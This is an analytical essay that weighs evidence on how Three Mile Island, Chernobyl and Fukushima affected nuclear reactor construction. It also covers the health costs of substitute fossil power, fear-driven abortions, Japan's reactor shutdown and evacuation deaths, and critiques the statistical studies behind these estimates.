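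Poberejsky and Gex reply that the 40% figure doesn't show that utilities began cancelling many more reactors already under construction. Utilities had abandoned only three such reactors before the accident, but they abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984. Of the 94 reactors under construction at the time of the accident, utilities finished 52 and cancelled 42. This is a good point, because a company usually loses far more by scrapping a half-built reactor than by withdrawing an order. But a glut of capacity would also have led companies to scrap half-built reactors around 1980.

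The accident and the economics also made each other worse. Suppose a new safety rule delays a plant by a year after its owner has borrowed $1 billion. At 6% interest the delay costs $60 million, and at 15% it costs $150 million. A rule that a utility could have afforded in 1965 might have ended a project in 1981. The 42 cancellations therefore cannot be divided cleanly between the accident and the economy. The accident was probably the deciding factor in some of them, but it cannot explain why new orders had all but stopped before it happened.

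Poberejsky and Gex argue for a much larger effect. They use a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries' nuclear building that tracked that of the United States before 1979, and attribute the gap that opened afterwards to the accident. They conclude that the United States could have had 200 more reactors today. But the gap also includes the effects of anything else that set the United States apart after 1979, such as its surplus of power stations and its new electricity law.

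They also estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power would have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths from air pollution. For this they extrapolate further, inferring from a fall in nuclear patents that reactors would have become about three times as powerful and would supply 94% of American electricity. The total depends too heavily on that extrapolation to count as a death toll of Three Mile Island.

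### Did the accident stop reactors elsewhere?

If dread of reactors stopped construction in the United States, it should have had some effect in other countries too, because people there heard the same news. Resources' *The accident heard around the world* reports that 97% of the French and 82% of the Japanese knew of the Three Mile Island accident, and that only 13% of the French thought a similar accident could not happen in their own country.

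*Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei, 2014) tested whether accidents reduced reactor building, using data on 31 countries that had nuclear power between 1965 and 2009. It modelled the generating capacity of the reactors that each country began building each year. The explanatory variables included the country's energy use, its building in the previous year, and three accidents, which were Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and a 1969 accident at Lucens in Switzerland. Csereklyei tried every possible duration for each accident's effect, rather than assuming that the effects were permanent. This took 30,504 regressions per country, from which she kept the combination of durations that fitted best. She then pooled the countries. Three Mile Island had a lasting negative effect on building in the United States but not worldwide, while Chernobyl reduced building worldwide.

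The American result is weaker than it looks, because any other lasting obstacle to building reactors that arose around 1979 would produce the same pattern in these data. Csereklyei tested interest rates, inflation and national income and found no significant effect, but the 1978 electricity law and the surplus of capacity remain possible explanations. Picking the best fit from thousands of combinations also makes it easier to find an effect by chance.

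Although the accident had no worldwide effect, Sweden reacted by holding a referendum, which led to a decision to phase out nuclear power by 2010. Csereklyei cites the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, who concluded that there would have been no referendum without Three Mile Island and that politicians' short-term interests were a major reason for it. But the Swedish government then let utilities load fuel into new reactors and build more, and about two-thirds of the country's plants were still running at the end of 2010.

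The CNAS commentary, which uses the accident to argue for AI safeguards, gives a far larger estimate. It associates Three Mile Island with a 72% decline in global reactor construction but cites only "statistical analysis", and the full text on the website Just Security does not name the analyst either. The most likely source is the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann. *Nuclear Inertia* (2011) describes the database he built of every nuclear plant constructed between 1965 and 2000 and nearly 75 accidents. His paper *Splitting Atoms* (2011) covers 123 countries and finds that major accidents make a country substantially less likely to build a reactor, especially if it is a democracy or new to nuclear power. Attributing the 72% figure to him is an inference, since neither the commentary nor the paper's summary confirms it.

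If the figure comes from Fuhrmann's work, CNAS has misdescribed it. Fuhrmann used a logit model, which estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. A country whose chance of building in a given year falls from 10% to 2.8% has become 72% less likely to build, but that does not mean the world builds 72% less. In such a model, a year in which the United States started a dozen reactors counts the same as a year in which it started one.

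This also helps to explain why Fuhrmann and Csereklyei disagree. Fuhrmann measured whether countries built reactors at all, while Csereklyei measured how much capacity they built. Her panel contains only countries with nuclear power, so it leaves out those that considered a first reactor and gave up the idea, where Fuhrmann found some of the strongest effects. The number of reactors started worldwide had also been falling since 1977, so anyone who simply compared the years before and after 1979 would attribute to the accident a decline that was already under way. Csereklyei's study is the better guide to how much building the accident prevented, and it does not support a global fall of anything like 72%.

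### Coal smoke in the Tennessee Valley

The most direct evidence of harm to people comes from the shutdown of reactors that were already running. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, shut down its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah nuclear plants for several years. Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, examined which power sources replaced them and how the health of babies born nearby was affected.

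The TVA's coal plants replaced the reactors' lost electricity about one for one. The Paradise plant produced about a quarter of the extra power, others produced less, and a few hardly changed their output. Severnini could therefore compare births in counties where coal plants burned more coal with births in counties where they did not, over the eighteen months before and after the shutdown. This comparison would cancel out anything that affected all the counties alike. The sample included almost 56,000 births.

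Around Paradise, average birth weight fell by 134 grams, from about 3,270, and pregnancies were almost four days shorter. Particle pollution there rose from between 40 and 50 micrograms per cubic metre to more than 50, still within the federal limit of 75. Around Cumberland, the plant with the next largest increase, pollution rose by a similar amount from a lower level, but birth weight did not change detectably. Severnini infers that particles do most of their damage above 50 micrograms.

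One county is limited evidence for that conclusion. The estimate implies that 10 extra micrograms of particles reduce birth weight by about 110 grams, while a review of other research, converted to the same measure, suggests 17.5 to 42 grams. Severnini told Science News, in *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*, that the size of the effect was "really, really surprising". The shift to coal is well established, and coal smoke probably did harm babies, but it may have reduced birth weight by much less than 134 grams. The study measured birth weight rather than deaths.

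Severnini blames the 1985 shutdowns at Browns Ferry and Sequoyah on the tougher inspections that followed Three Mile Island. This may be partly right, since NRC inspectors recorded 652 violations at Browns Ferry between 1981 and 1984, and a more lenient agency might have recorded fewer. But Browns Ferry had suffered a serious fire in 1975, four years before the accident. The TVA stopped the plant's reactors in March 1985 after trouble with the water-level instruments in one of them. At Sequoyah, new rules prompted the TVA to hire a contractor to check the plant before the NRC did. The contractor found that operators could not safely shut down the reactors in an accident, and the TVA closed them itself that August.

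Severnini also quotes the Union of Concerned Scientists, which blamed the closures on a "regulatory bias" that inquiries into Three Mile Island had identified. He takes this to mean that the NRC was singling out nuclear plants. But the commission of inquiry had criticised the agency for being too lax, so the phrase more naturally means that the NRC had let problems build up until the plants had to close.

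The closures came six years after Three Mile Island, and by then inspectors and engineers had found specific faults, so panic is a poor explanation for them. The harm from coal smoke followed the closures within months, because the coal plants already existed. To show that the closures were an overreaction, one would have to weigh that harm against the risk of running the reactors unrepaired, which Severnini does not estimate. A better criticism may be that the TVA and the NRC took too long over the repairs. Sequoyah stayed shut for more than three years and Browns Ferry for about five, while coal plants replaced their power.

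## Chernobyl and the reactors that were not built

Three Mile Island frightened people without visibly hurting anyone. Chernobyl killed people and contaminated large parts of Europe, and it is the accident people most often blame for ending the growth of nuclear power.

The Chernobyl accident, as Csereklyei describes it, began with a badly planned test. On April 26, 1986, operators were testing whether a turbine still spinning after a shutdown could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They let the reactor's power fall too low, withdrew nearly all the control rods to raise it again, and overrode the automatic shutdown. In most reactors the chain reaction slows when cooling water boils away, but in this Soviet design it speeds up. When the operators pressed the emergency button, the rods dropped too slowly, and their graphite ends briefly increased the power. Explosions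 threw fuel out of the core, and graphite burned for ten days. The reactor had no proper containment structure because enclosing so tall a reactor in concrete would have doubled the cost.

Soviet engineers had known since 1983 that the control rods in Chernobyl's type of reactor were flawed. The accident was therefore strong evidence against other reactors of that type, and much weaker evidence against the reactors most Western countries used. But it also showed that trained staff could break one safety rule after another, which could happen anywhere.

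### Counted deaths and projected deaths

WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005) summarises the findings of the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. By mid-2005, scientists had directly attributed fewer than 50 deaths to radiation from the accident, almost all of them among rescue workers. About 4,000 people, most of them children in 1986, had developed thyroid cancer, many after drinking milk that contained radioactive iodine. Almost 99% of these patients survived, but at least nine had died.

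The Forum's better-known figure of up to 4,000 deaths is mostly a projection. It covers about 600,000 of the most exposed people, including emergency workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas. About 150,000 of them, or a quarter, would be expected to die of cancer anyway. Another 4,000 deaths would raise that number by about 3%, too little to detect in most of the group. The Forum's report, reposted as *2005 Chernobyl forum* (2021), says it is impossible to assess the number of fatal cancers caused by the accident with any precision.

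Projections are larger when they cover more people. A 2006 WHO report put excess cancer deaths at up to 9,000, according to UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*. For Europe as a whole, Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* gives an estimate of tens of thousands of cancer cases over 80 years, not all of them fatal.

### Harm from the fear itself

The Chernobyl Forum called the effect on mental health the largest public health problem the accident had created. Many residents of the affected areas expected to die young and blamed radiation for every illness. WHO describes some as excessively cautious and others as reckless, drinking heavily or eating mushrooms from areas still highly contaminated. It attributes this behavior partly to a lack of accurate information. The collapse of the Soviet economy a few years later made these problems worse, so fear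 of radiation was not the only cause.

The authorities also moved about 350,000 people out of their homes, 116,000 of them from the worst-affected area immediately after the accident. The Forum described relocation as deeply traumatic. The later relocations did little to reduce exposure, so they may be a clearer example of a government's response adding to the harm of an accident than anything that happened to nuclear power. Whether these later moves were an overreaction depends on what officials knew about the doses at the time.

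Fear may also have led some women to end pregnancies they would otherwise have continued. The best-known case is Greece, the subject of a 1987 article by Trichopoulos, Zavitsanos and colleagues, *The victims of chernobyl in Greece*. Births there fell sharply in January 1987. *Increase in Induced Abortions in Europe*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, cites an estimate that women aborted 23% of early pregnancies in May 1986. Many of the babies due in January were conceived before the accident, so couples delaying conception cannot explain the whole decline. Official abortion figures are inconclusive because Greece legalised abortion in 1986.

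Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. For Italy, the ministry estimates that there were 28 to 52 unnecessary abortions a day for five months, or roughly 4,000 to 8,000 in total. *Reduction of births in Italy after the Chernobyl accident* (1990) reports that the birth rate fell 7.2% in February 1987 and rebounded in the spring. Total births in the first half of the year were almost exactly as expected, at 264,241 against 263,659. Many Italian couples seem to have delayed having a child by a few months. In Denmark abortions increased, especially where radiation had risen most, although the doses were too low to cause more than a negligible number of birth defects. *Legally induced abortions in Denmark after Chernobyl* (1991) concludes that public anxiety led to more fetal deaths there than the accident did.

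The ministry lists no increase in abortions for Sweden, Norway or Hungary. Births still fell in all three early in 1987, according to *Reduction in live births in Japan*, which suggests that couples there also delayed pregnancy. Vice's *Why hundreds of thousands of women ended their pregnancies after Chernobyl* makes a much larger claim in its title, but official statistics for Soviet Ukraine and Belarus, where people had most to fear, show no significant increase in abortions between 1985 and 1986. It is plausible that there were a few thousand extra abortions across Europe, but not hundreds of thousands.

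### How governments responded

Few pollsters were asking about nuclear power in 1986, but *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites surveys from Finland. Just after the Chernobyl accident, the share of people there with a positive opinion of nuclear power fell from 35% to 22%, and the share with a negative opinion rose from 32% to 44%.

Italy had the clearest political response. Its voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and the country then shut all four of its plants. The vote came less than two years after Chernobyl and followed a surge of public fear, so Italy fits the popular account of nuclear power better than the United States does, though it had few plants to close. Finland halted plans for new reactors and did not begin building another until 2005. Sweden had already voted to phase out nuclear power after Three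 Mile Island, and its government resisted intense public pressure to do so faster.

Other responses dealt with specific dangers. Engineers added neutron absorbers and faster shutdown systems to the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors. Governments agreed to notify one another of accidents that could affect other countries, after the Soviet Union had kept the Chernobyl accident quiet until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Britain restricted produce from almost 10,000 farms, with more than 4 million sheep, because radioactive rain had fallen on their land. Some restrictions lasted until 2012.

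Japan kept building reactors after Chernobyl, and Csereklyei finds no negative effect of the accident there. South Korea also built at a substantial rate. Both countries depended heavily on imported fuel and, unlike Italy, could not easily bring in gas or electricity from their neighbours.

### The estimate of 389 missing reactors

Makarin and colleagues make the largest claim about Chernobyl's indirect harm. They estimate that the accident prevented 389 nuclear plants from being built, and that air pollution from the fuels burned instead has taken 318 million years of life. They label the latest version of their paper, from July 2024, preliminary.

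The study covers the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. It compares the average yearly change in the number of working reactors per country before and after Chernobyl. It also makes this comparison separately for the 15 countries that were firmly democratic in 1985, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors. The table shows how many fewer reactors the average country added each year after the accident.

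| Method | All 34 countries | 15 democracies | 19 other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 0.30 fewer | 0.70 fewer | No significant change |
| Allowing for national income | 0.68 fewer | 1.19 fewer | 0.28 fewer |
| Allowing for each country's own trend | 0.61 fewer | 1.01 fewer | 0.30 fewer |

The figure of 389 comes from the simple comparison, which gives a shortfall of 0.301 reactors per country per year across 34 countries and 38 years (0.301 × 34 × 38). Almost all of the shortfall is in the democracies. The other two methods would give about 880 and 790 missing reactors, so Makarin and colleagues chose the most cautious of their three estimates. But the answer varies this much depending on what one assumes would have happened without the accident.

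To estimate the years of life lost because reactors were not built, they used satellite measurements of airborne particles from 2001 to 2020. When a nuclear plant opened, the particle reading over the nearest city fell by about 47 points from an average of 239, or about a fifth. This estimate excludes China, where the effect seemed larger. They converted the satellite reading into a concentration of fine particles with a NASA formula, and then into life expectancy with the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index. Multiplying by the number of people nearby, they calculated that one more plant would save 816,058 years of life. For 389 plants, that comes to about 318 million years.

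Makarin and colleagues caution against taking this total literally. Their pollution data begin long after the accident, and a nuclear plant may have displaced more or less fossil fuel in the 1980s than later. They also draw no conclusion about whether the world is worse off overall, because they cannot put a value on the meltdowns that building fewer reactors may have prevented.

### Problems with the estimate

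The most serious problem is that reactors take years to build, so the number that opened in 1985 mostly reflects decisions made in the 1970s. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors years before Chernobyl, so openings in the United States were bound to stop soon even without the accident. Makarin and colleagues nevertheless extend the earlier trend and conclude that Chernobyl kept the country from building 173 reactors, nearly twice the 90 it had in 1985. They attribute 141 million lost years of life to the absence of those reactors, but very little of that loss can be due to Chernobyl.

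The same delay has misled readers of the study. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a favourable review, finds it surprising that Three Mile Island had very little effect on American construction while Chernobyl ended it. But the charts it discusses count working reactors, and construction of the reactors that opened in the early 1980s had begun before Three Mile Island.

A similar delay occurred worldwide. Scientific American reports that about 20 reactors a year came online in the 15 years before Chernobyl, but only about four a year by five years after it. Openings would probably have declined in the late 1980s anyway, because countries had been starting fewer reactors since the late 1970s. A refusal to start new reactors after the accident can explain little of the drop, since a reactor due to open in 1991 would normally have been under construction before it. But Chernobyl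 could have slowed projects that were already under way. An earlier version of the study, Qian (2023), *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the worldwide slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies.

Planners had also greatly overestimated demand. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to need the output of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. About 500 would have met average demand that year. A trend from the years when utilities believed such forecasts is a poor guide to what they would have built later.

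The split between democracies and other countries is also less clear than it looks. The democracies had most of the reactors, so their growth could fall further. France already got about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power in the mid-1980s and sometimes had to run its plants below capacity. Japan, also a democracy, kept building reactors. The study classifies countries by their government in 1985, so it counts South Korea as undemocratic even for the decades after it began holding free elections.

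The calculation also mixes units, because the 389 figure counts reactors, while the reduction in pollution is for a whole plant, and many plants have several reactors. If the missing plants had averaged two reactors each, there would have been about 195 of them, and the loss would fall to about 159 million years of life. The pollution estimate may not apply well to the West either. Few Western countries opened plants between 2001 and 2020, so the estimate must be based largely on places where the air was dirtier or more people lived nearby. The reviewer at Marginal Revolution adds that the Air Quality Life Index gives relatively high estimates of the harm from pollution, though he still thinks that Chernobyl killed far more people through air pollution than through radiation.

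He may well be right, even if the total is much too high. Suppose that another accident like Chernobyl would kill 30,000 people, each losing 15 years of life. That is 450,000 years of life, so it would take about 70 such accidents to match even a tenth of the 318 million years. If all 389 reactors had run for 38 years, that would have been about 14,800 reactor-years. At the pessimistic rate of one severe accident in 3,000 reactor-years, that implies about five accidents, few of which would likely be as bad as Chernobyl.

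In health terms, then, the world was probably worse off whenever the accident prevented a reactor and fossil fuels took its place. This comparison leaves out the cost of Chernobyl's emergency response and cleanup, about $68 billion, and the price of the reactors themselves, which was often a good reason not to build them. Most of the reactors that were not built cannot be traced to any particular rule, so even if many people died because of their absence, those deaths would not be evidence of regulatory overreaction in the way that a closure like Italy's might be.

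### Older reactors ran for longer

People who opposed new reactors after Chernobyl presumably wanted to reduce the risk of accidents. Makarin and colleagues argue that the slowdown partly defeated that purpose, because democracies met demand by running old reactors past their planned retirement dates. After 1986, reactors in democracies became almost four years older on average, relative to those in other countries, and had earlier designs.

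Makarin and colleagues used records of nuclear incidents between 1950 and 2014 to estimate how the risk of an incident depends on a reactor's age and design. The risk rose with age, and rose faster as reactors got older. By this estimate, the risk of the average reactor in a democracy increased, relative to reactors elsewhere, by about a quarter of the average risk. They also cite engineers' estimates that newer designs would have 3 to 60 cases of core damage per 100 million reactor-years, compared with 1,000 for the previous generation.

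This is a real cost of stopping construction without closing existing plants. The result shows that the average reactor became more dangerous, but it doesn't establish that total risk rose, because a country with twice as many reactors may have more accidents even if each reactor is safer. Most of the recorded incidents were also far less serious than a meltdown.

### Who used the fear

Policy after an accident can depend on who lobbies legislators and finances campaigns, as well as on public fear. Makarin and colleagues argue that the fossil fuel industry, which had opposed nuclear power since the 1950s, took advantage of the Chernobyl accident. They looked for evidence in American politics, American newspapers and the British Parliament.

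For the United States, they matched donations from fossil fuel companies with votes in Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. They compared each member's votes when the member had received more of this money with the same member's votes when they had received less, so lasting differences between members cannot explain the results. Before Chernobyl, members who received more were, if anything, less likely to vote against nuclear power. Afterwards, members who received more were more likely to vote against it, especially on close votes. Donations from fossil fuel companies also rose by about 40% in the 1986 election cycle, relative to donations from companies outside the energy industry, and stayed high for around a decade.

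The evidence for the rise in donations is statistically weak, and the companies had another reason to spend more on politics. Oil prices collapsed after Saudi Arabia tripled its production in 1985, as Csereklyei notes. The coding of votes is also debatable, because one of the bills that Makarin and colleagues classify as anti-nuclear would have set up permanent stores for radioactive waste, which the industry needed.

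Makarin and colleagues then examined the three largest daily newspapers in each state. Fossil fuel companies did not buy more advertising after the accident, but newspapers that had carried more of their advertisements beforehand later published more articles critical of nuclear power. Doubling the share of these advertisements was associated with roughly a fifth more such articles. Makarin and colleagues suggest that editors may have wanted to please their advertisers. Editors may also have been writing for readers who worked in coal or oil, since newspapers in mining and drilling regions would naturally carry more fossil fuel advertisements.

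The British evidence is stronger. In 1985 the miners lost a long strike against Margaret Thatcher's government, which saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on them. Miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament. After Chernobyl, those members each gave about 1.5 more anti-nuclear speeches a year than their colleagues. The average for all members was about one every four years. The sponsored members did not speak significantly more about health or clean water, and members sponsored by other unions did not turn against nuclear power in the same way. The increase began in 1987, shortly before a general election, rather than in the first months after the accident, which suggests campaigning more than panic.

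These miners and oil companies resemble Kuran and Sunstein's "availability entrepreneurs". Environmentalists mattered too. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics. Many leading environmentalists of the period openly preferred coal to nuclear power.

Chernobyl made people afraid, and organised interests used that fear. Nobody has shown how many reactors this stopped. A central board made most of Britain's decisions about nuclear power, and Parliament rarely voted on them. In the United States, utilities had already stopped ordering new reactors before the accident.

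### How long the effect lasted

Csereklyei's study is a useful check because it measures construction starts, which follow countries' decisions more closely than openings do. She estimates that without Chernobyl, countries would have started building about 82% more capacity a year during the periods when the accident affected them. When she allowed for the long decline in construction, the estimated effect shrank by about a third but remained statistically significant. She found no effect of Chernobyl in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with 173 missing American reactors.

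In her results, the effect lasted until 1995 in China, 1999 in India and 2005 in South Korea. In Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Mexico and South Africa, it was still present when her data ended in 2009. She concludes that the effect can wear off after ten to thirty years, but the dates for individual countries are unreliable. Her model estimates a large negative effect for South Korea in the years when it was building steadily, and attributes Finland's long pause to Three Mile Island. France may have stopped building mainly because it already had enough reactors.

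Distance from Chernobyl does not explain which countries recovered. Csereklyei found no pattern, and the Kennan Institute, a research centre in Washington, observes that countries closer to the plant seem less affected by the memory of the disaster. Ukraine, the extreme case, came to depend on nuclear power for more than half of its electricity, and thirty years after the accident it was extending the lives of its Soviet-era reactors, according to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*. Worldwide, nuclear capacity kept growing after 1986, but more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026). Isachenkov's *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (2026) reported that by the fortieth anniversary in April, the war in Iran was pushing governments back towards nuclear power.

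## Japan's reactor shutdown and evacuation after Fukushima

Japan kept building reactors after Chernobyl, and by 2011 they supplied about 30% of its electricity. On March 11 that year, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami 13 to 15 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant on the northeast coast. The water cut off power to the cooling systems, and the cores of several reactors melted. Fourteen months later, no reactor in Japan was running. Economists have since blamed the shutdown for thousands of deaths, which would make it the clearest case of a government's response to an accident causing further harm.

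### How the reactors went offline

Japan's reactors closed for several reasons, not because of a single law or order. World Nuclear News' *Japanese reactors await restart approvals* (2012) reported that in January 2012 only five of the country's 54 reactors were operating. The tsunami or a government request had stopped 17. The other 32 had closed for routine inspections, required every 13 months, and the government had not let them restart.

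After the accident, the government required stress tests, which estimate how large an earthquake or tsunami a plant could survive. Reactors already closed for inspection had to pass the first stage before reopening. Government agencies, an expert panel and finally ministers would review the results. The remaining reactors closed one by one as their inspections fell due. The last, Tomari 3 on the northern island of Hokkaido, closed on May 5, 2012. Its inspection would take about 71 days, but nobody knew when it could restart, according to World Nuclear News' *Last Japanese reactor in outage*.

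By then the government wanted to restart two reactors at the Ohi plant in Fukui prefecture, but local residents and officials objected. The chief cabinet secretary said the government could go ahead anyway because the law did not require local consent (Tech Wire Asia, *Japan Sets New Safety Standards for Nuclear Plants*), but ignoring local authorities would have been politically risky (Insurance Journal, 2012). *What Price Nuclear Zero for Japan?* (Quintana, 2012) attributes the complete shutdown to this opposition and to delays in setting up a new regulator.

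The order in which reactors closed depended largely on the inspection calendar, not on how dangerous each one was. The Ikata 2 reactor ran for ten months after the accident, closed in January 2012 for a three-month inspection, and then had to wait for permission to reopen. It is hard to see why it would have been safe enough to run in December but too dangerous in April. Closing reactors gradually gave utilities time to find other power, but it also meant that the government never had to decide whether the country would be safer with all of them closed.

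Public fear made restarts harder. AsiaGlobal Online describes a substantial swing in opinion against nuclear power, along with distrust of the government and the industry. In July 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan said he no longer believed Japan could run reactors safely, because the country was so prone to earthquakes and tsunamis. *Power Politics* (Kingston, 2012) adds that the government dropped plans to get half the country's electricity from nuclear power.

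### The new regulator

The first complete shutdown lasted until July 2012, when the Ohi plant restarted. But Ohi later closed again, and in May 2014 a court in Fukui barred its owner from reopening it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Japan Nuclear Restarts*. No other reactor restarted until August 2015, although a pro-nuclear government had taken office in 2012.

Much of this delay came from a change in who regulated the plants. Until 2011, a single ministry both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Agency for Natural Resources and Energy now admits in *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants* that Japan had fallen into a "myth of safety", the belief that accidents would never happen. In 2012 the government created an independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority. Its standards, which took effect in July 2013, require plants to protect their backup power from flooding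 and to prepare for stronger earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and terrorist attacks. R&D World reported that these standards were also the first to be compulsory.

Koppenborg (2021) argues in *Nuclear Restart Politics* that only six reactors were operating in 2020, despite eight years of political support, because the network of politicians, officials and companies behind nuclear power had lost control over how policy was carried out. In *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance*, she argues that the new regulator resisted the industry's influence and made utilities spend more on safety. So while fear helped to close the reactors, it does not fully explain why they stayed closed. A regulator that enforces real standards after decades of weak ones will be slow at first, even without public panic.

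### Dearer electricity and deaths in the cold

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) give the best-known estimate of the harm in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*. They argue that closing the reactors raised electricity prices, which led households to use less heating and caused more deaths in very cold weather.

To replace the reactors, power companies imported fossil fuels and brought old, often idle plants back into service. In four years, the share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62% to 88%. Each of Japan's ten electricity regions had a single company supplying households, which needed the government's permission to raise its basic rates. The regions' reliance on nuclear power had ranged from zero to 44%, so prices rose by different amounts and at different times. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region and 33%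 in Hokkaido, but by 14% in Okinawa, which had no reactors.

Neidell and colleagues used these differences to estimate how people responded, using monthly data from 2007 to 2014 for 21 large cities where 28% of the population lived. A 10% rise in price reduced household electricity use by about 3%. The reduction came about two months later, probably because people noticed the increase only when the bill arrived. Electric air conditioners provide most of Japan's heating as well as its cooling, and the response was clearer in winter than in summer.

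They then compared deaths with temperature and found that a day below freezing increased a city's deaths that month by about 0.7%, relative to a day at 15 to 19°C. Higher electricity prices made freezing weather deadlier, and a 10% price rise accounted for about a third of the usual effect. The additional deaths were from heart and circulatory disease, which cold is known to worsen.

For 2011 to 2014, they attributed 1,683 deaths a year in the 21 cities to freezing weather, and 320 of those to higher prices. That makes 1,280 deaths from higher prices over the four years. If the rest of the country had the same weather and responded in the same way, the national total would be more than 4,500.

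The chain of causes is plausible, and Neidell and colleagues cite research from the United States which found that cheaper heating reduced winter deaths. But one of their results fits this explanation badly. Hours between 0 and 4°C were about as deadly as freezing hours and five times as common, yet higher prices did not make them deadlier. The best estimate of the price effect in that range was negative. They left it out of the total because it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but including it would have cancelled out all the extra deaths.

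Freezing hours were also spread very unevenly, with about 2,000 a year in Sapporo, in Hokkaido, and an average of 43 in cities in the Tokyo region. Sapporo therefore contributes heavily to the total, although many homes in the north heat with kerosene or gas. The effect of price remained when Neidell and colleagues excluded Hokkaido, so it was not a product of the northern winters, but the number of deaths is less certain than the effect itself.

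The total may be too low because the estimate for each year counts only deaths from that year's price increase, which averaged 5.8%, although people were still paying the increases from earlier years.

### How much of the price rise came from the shutdown

Electricity prices in Japan would have risen in these years even with the reactors running. Oil rose above $100 a barrel in 2012, mainly because of instability in the Middle East. In Okinawa and in Chugoku, where reactors had supplied only 3% of the power, prices still rose by 14% and 15%. If prices would have risen by about that much everywhere without the shutdown, the shutdown explains somewhat more than half of the increase in Tokyo, Hokkaido and the Kansai region around Osaka.

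He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, divide the national increase differently, attributing about 45% to higher basic rates, 35% to the cost of imported fuel and 20% to a surcharge to subsidise renewable energy. They consider the last two very unlikely to have been due to the accident. That is probably too strong, because companies that burned more imported fuel were more exposed to its price, and the government introduced new subsidies for renewables in the year after the accident.

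If the shutdown caused 45% to 60% of the price increase, it also caused roughly that share of the deaths. That would be about 600 to 800 in the 21 cities, or 2,000 to 2,700 nationwide.

### Hot summers and air conditioning

He and Tanaka think prices were only a small part of the problem. To avoid blackouts, the government set targets for saving electricity in summer, including 15% in the Tokyo region in 2011. Air conditioning used almost half the electricity in Japanese homes in summer, so officials asked people to use fans instead, or set their air conditioners no lower than 28°C. None of this was compulsory, but people complied. In the Tokyo and Tohoku regions, the average setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer.

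Targets were higher where people had relied more on nuclear power, so He and Tanaka could use data from 2008 to 2015 to test whether hot weather became deadlier in places with higher targets. They left out the three prefectures that the tsunami had damaged most, but found similar results when they included them. At the average target of 8.2%, the extra deaths from a day above 30°C rose from about 0.09 to 0.25 per 100,000 people. Ambulance trips for heatstroke also increased.

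Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka estimate that the electricity-saving campaigns led to about 7,710 early deaths a year, almost all among people over 65 and about 60% of them in summer. They put Neidell and colleagues' estimate of deaths from higher electricity prices at about 1,100 a year for the whole country. Higher prices were among the reasons people saved electricity, so the two figures overlap and adding them would count some deaths twice. He and Tanaka calculate that prices explain only 10% to 30% of the savings in summer, which may be why Neidell and colleagues found no increase in deaths from heat.

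The evidence that people used less air conditioning is strong, and the ambulance records make it likely that some of them died as a result. The total of 7,710 deaths is harder to accept. It implies about 3,000 deaths a year outside summer, when the government was not campaigning and people saved much less electricity. The effect on older people was largest from 2013 to 2015, rather than in the first two summers, when the shortage was new.

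It is debatable whether the shutdown caused these deaths. The Fukushima plant had supplied Tokyo, so the region would have been short of power in 2011 whatever the government decided about other reactors. Officials could also have prevented many of the deaths without restarting any reactors, by telling older people to keep their air conditioning on. If He and Tanaka's estimates are even roughly right, more people died because of poor advice about saving electricity than because of high prices.

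### Air pollution

After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the main concern about closing or not building reactors was the smoke from coal burned in their place. In Japan, gas replaced much more of the lost power than coal did. Kharecha and Sato, in *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany*, found that from 2011 to 2017 Japan generated 155 terawatt-hours more from coal and 633 more from gas than it would have at 2010 levels. They estimate that coal power kills 12 people per terawatt-hour and gas power 0.77, which implies about 2,300 deaths, with a range of 1,150 to 2,990. Coal accounts for about four-fifths of these deaths, though it provided only a fifth of the extra power.

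Kharecha and Sato also give a much larger figure: Japan could have prevented up to 21,000 deaths by reducing coal power by as much as it reduced nuclear power. This is a fair criticism of Japan's energy policy, but the shutdown did not cause most of these deaths, because pollution would have killed those people even if the reactors had kept running.

Even the figure of 2,300 is based on death rates from other research rather than on deaths in Japan. He and Tanaka found no significant increase in air pollution in places with higher saving targets, perhaps because Japan's power stations are far from its cities or have good filters. Their test was not designed to detect small changes near particular power stations, so one or two thousand deaths remain possible.

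### How many people the evacuation killed

About 160,000 people from Fukushima prefecture were living away from home in May 2012, according to Fukushima Prefecture's *Transition of the number of evacuees* (2026). Many had lived in areas the government ordered evacuated. Others left without being ordered to, for reasons that included fear of radiation.

Moving was dangerous for frail people, and so was living for years in temporary housing. Japan officially classes a death as "disaster-related" if injuries from a disaster or the physical strain of evacuation led to a fatal illness. The Reconstruction Agency's latest count, *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026), lists 2,350 such deaths in Fukushima by the end of 2025. Of those who died, 2,112 were over 65.

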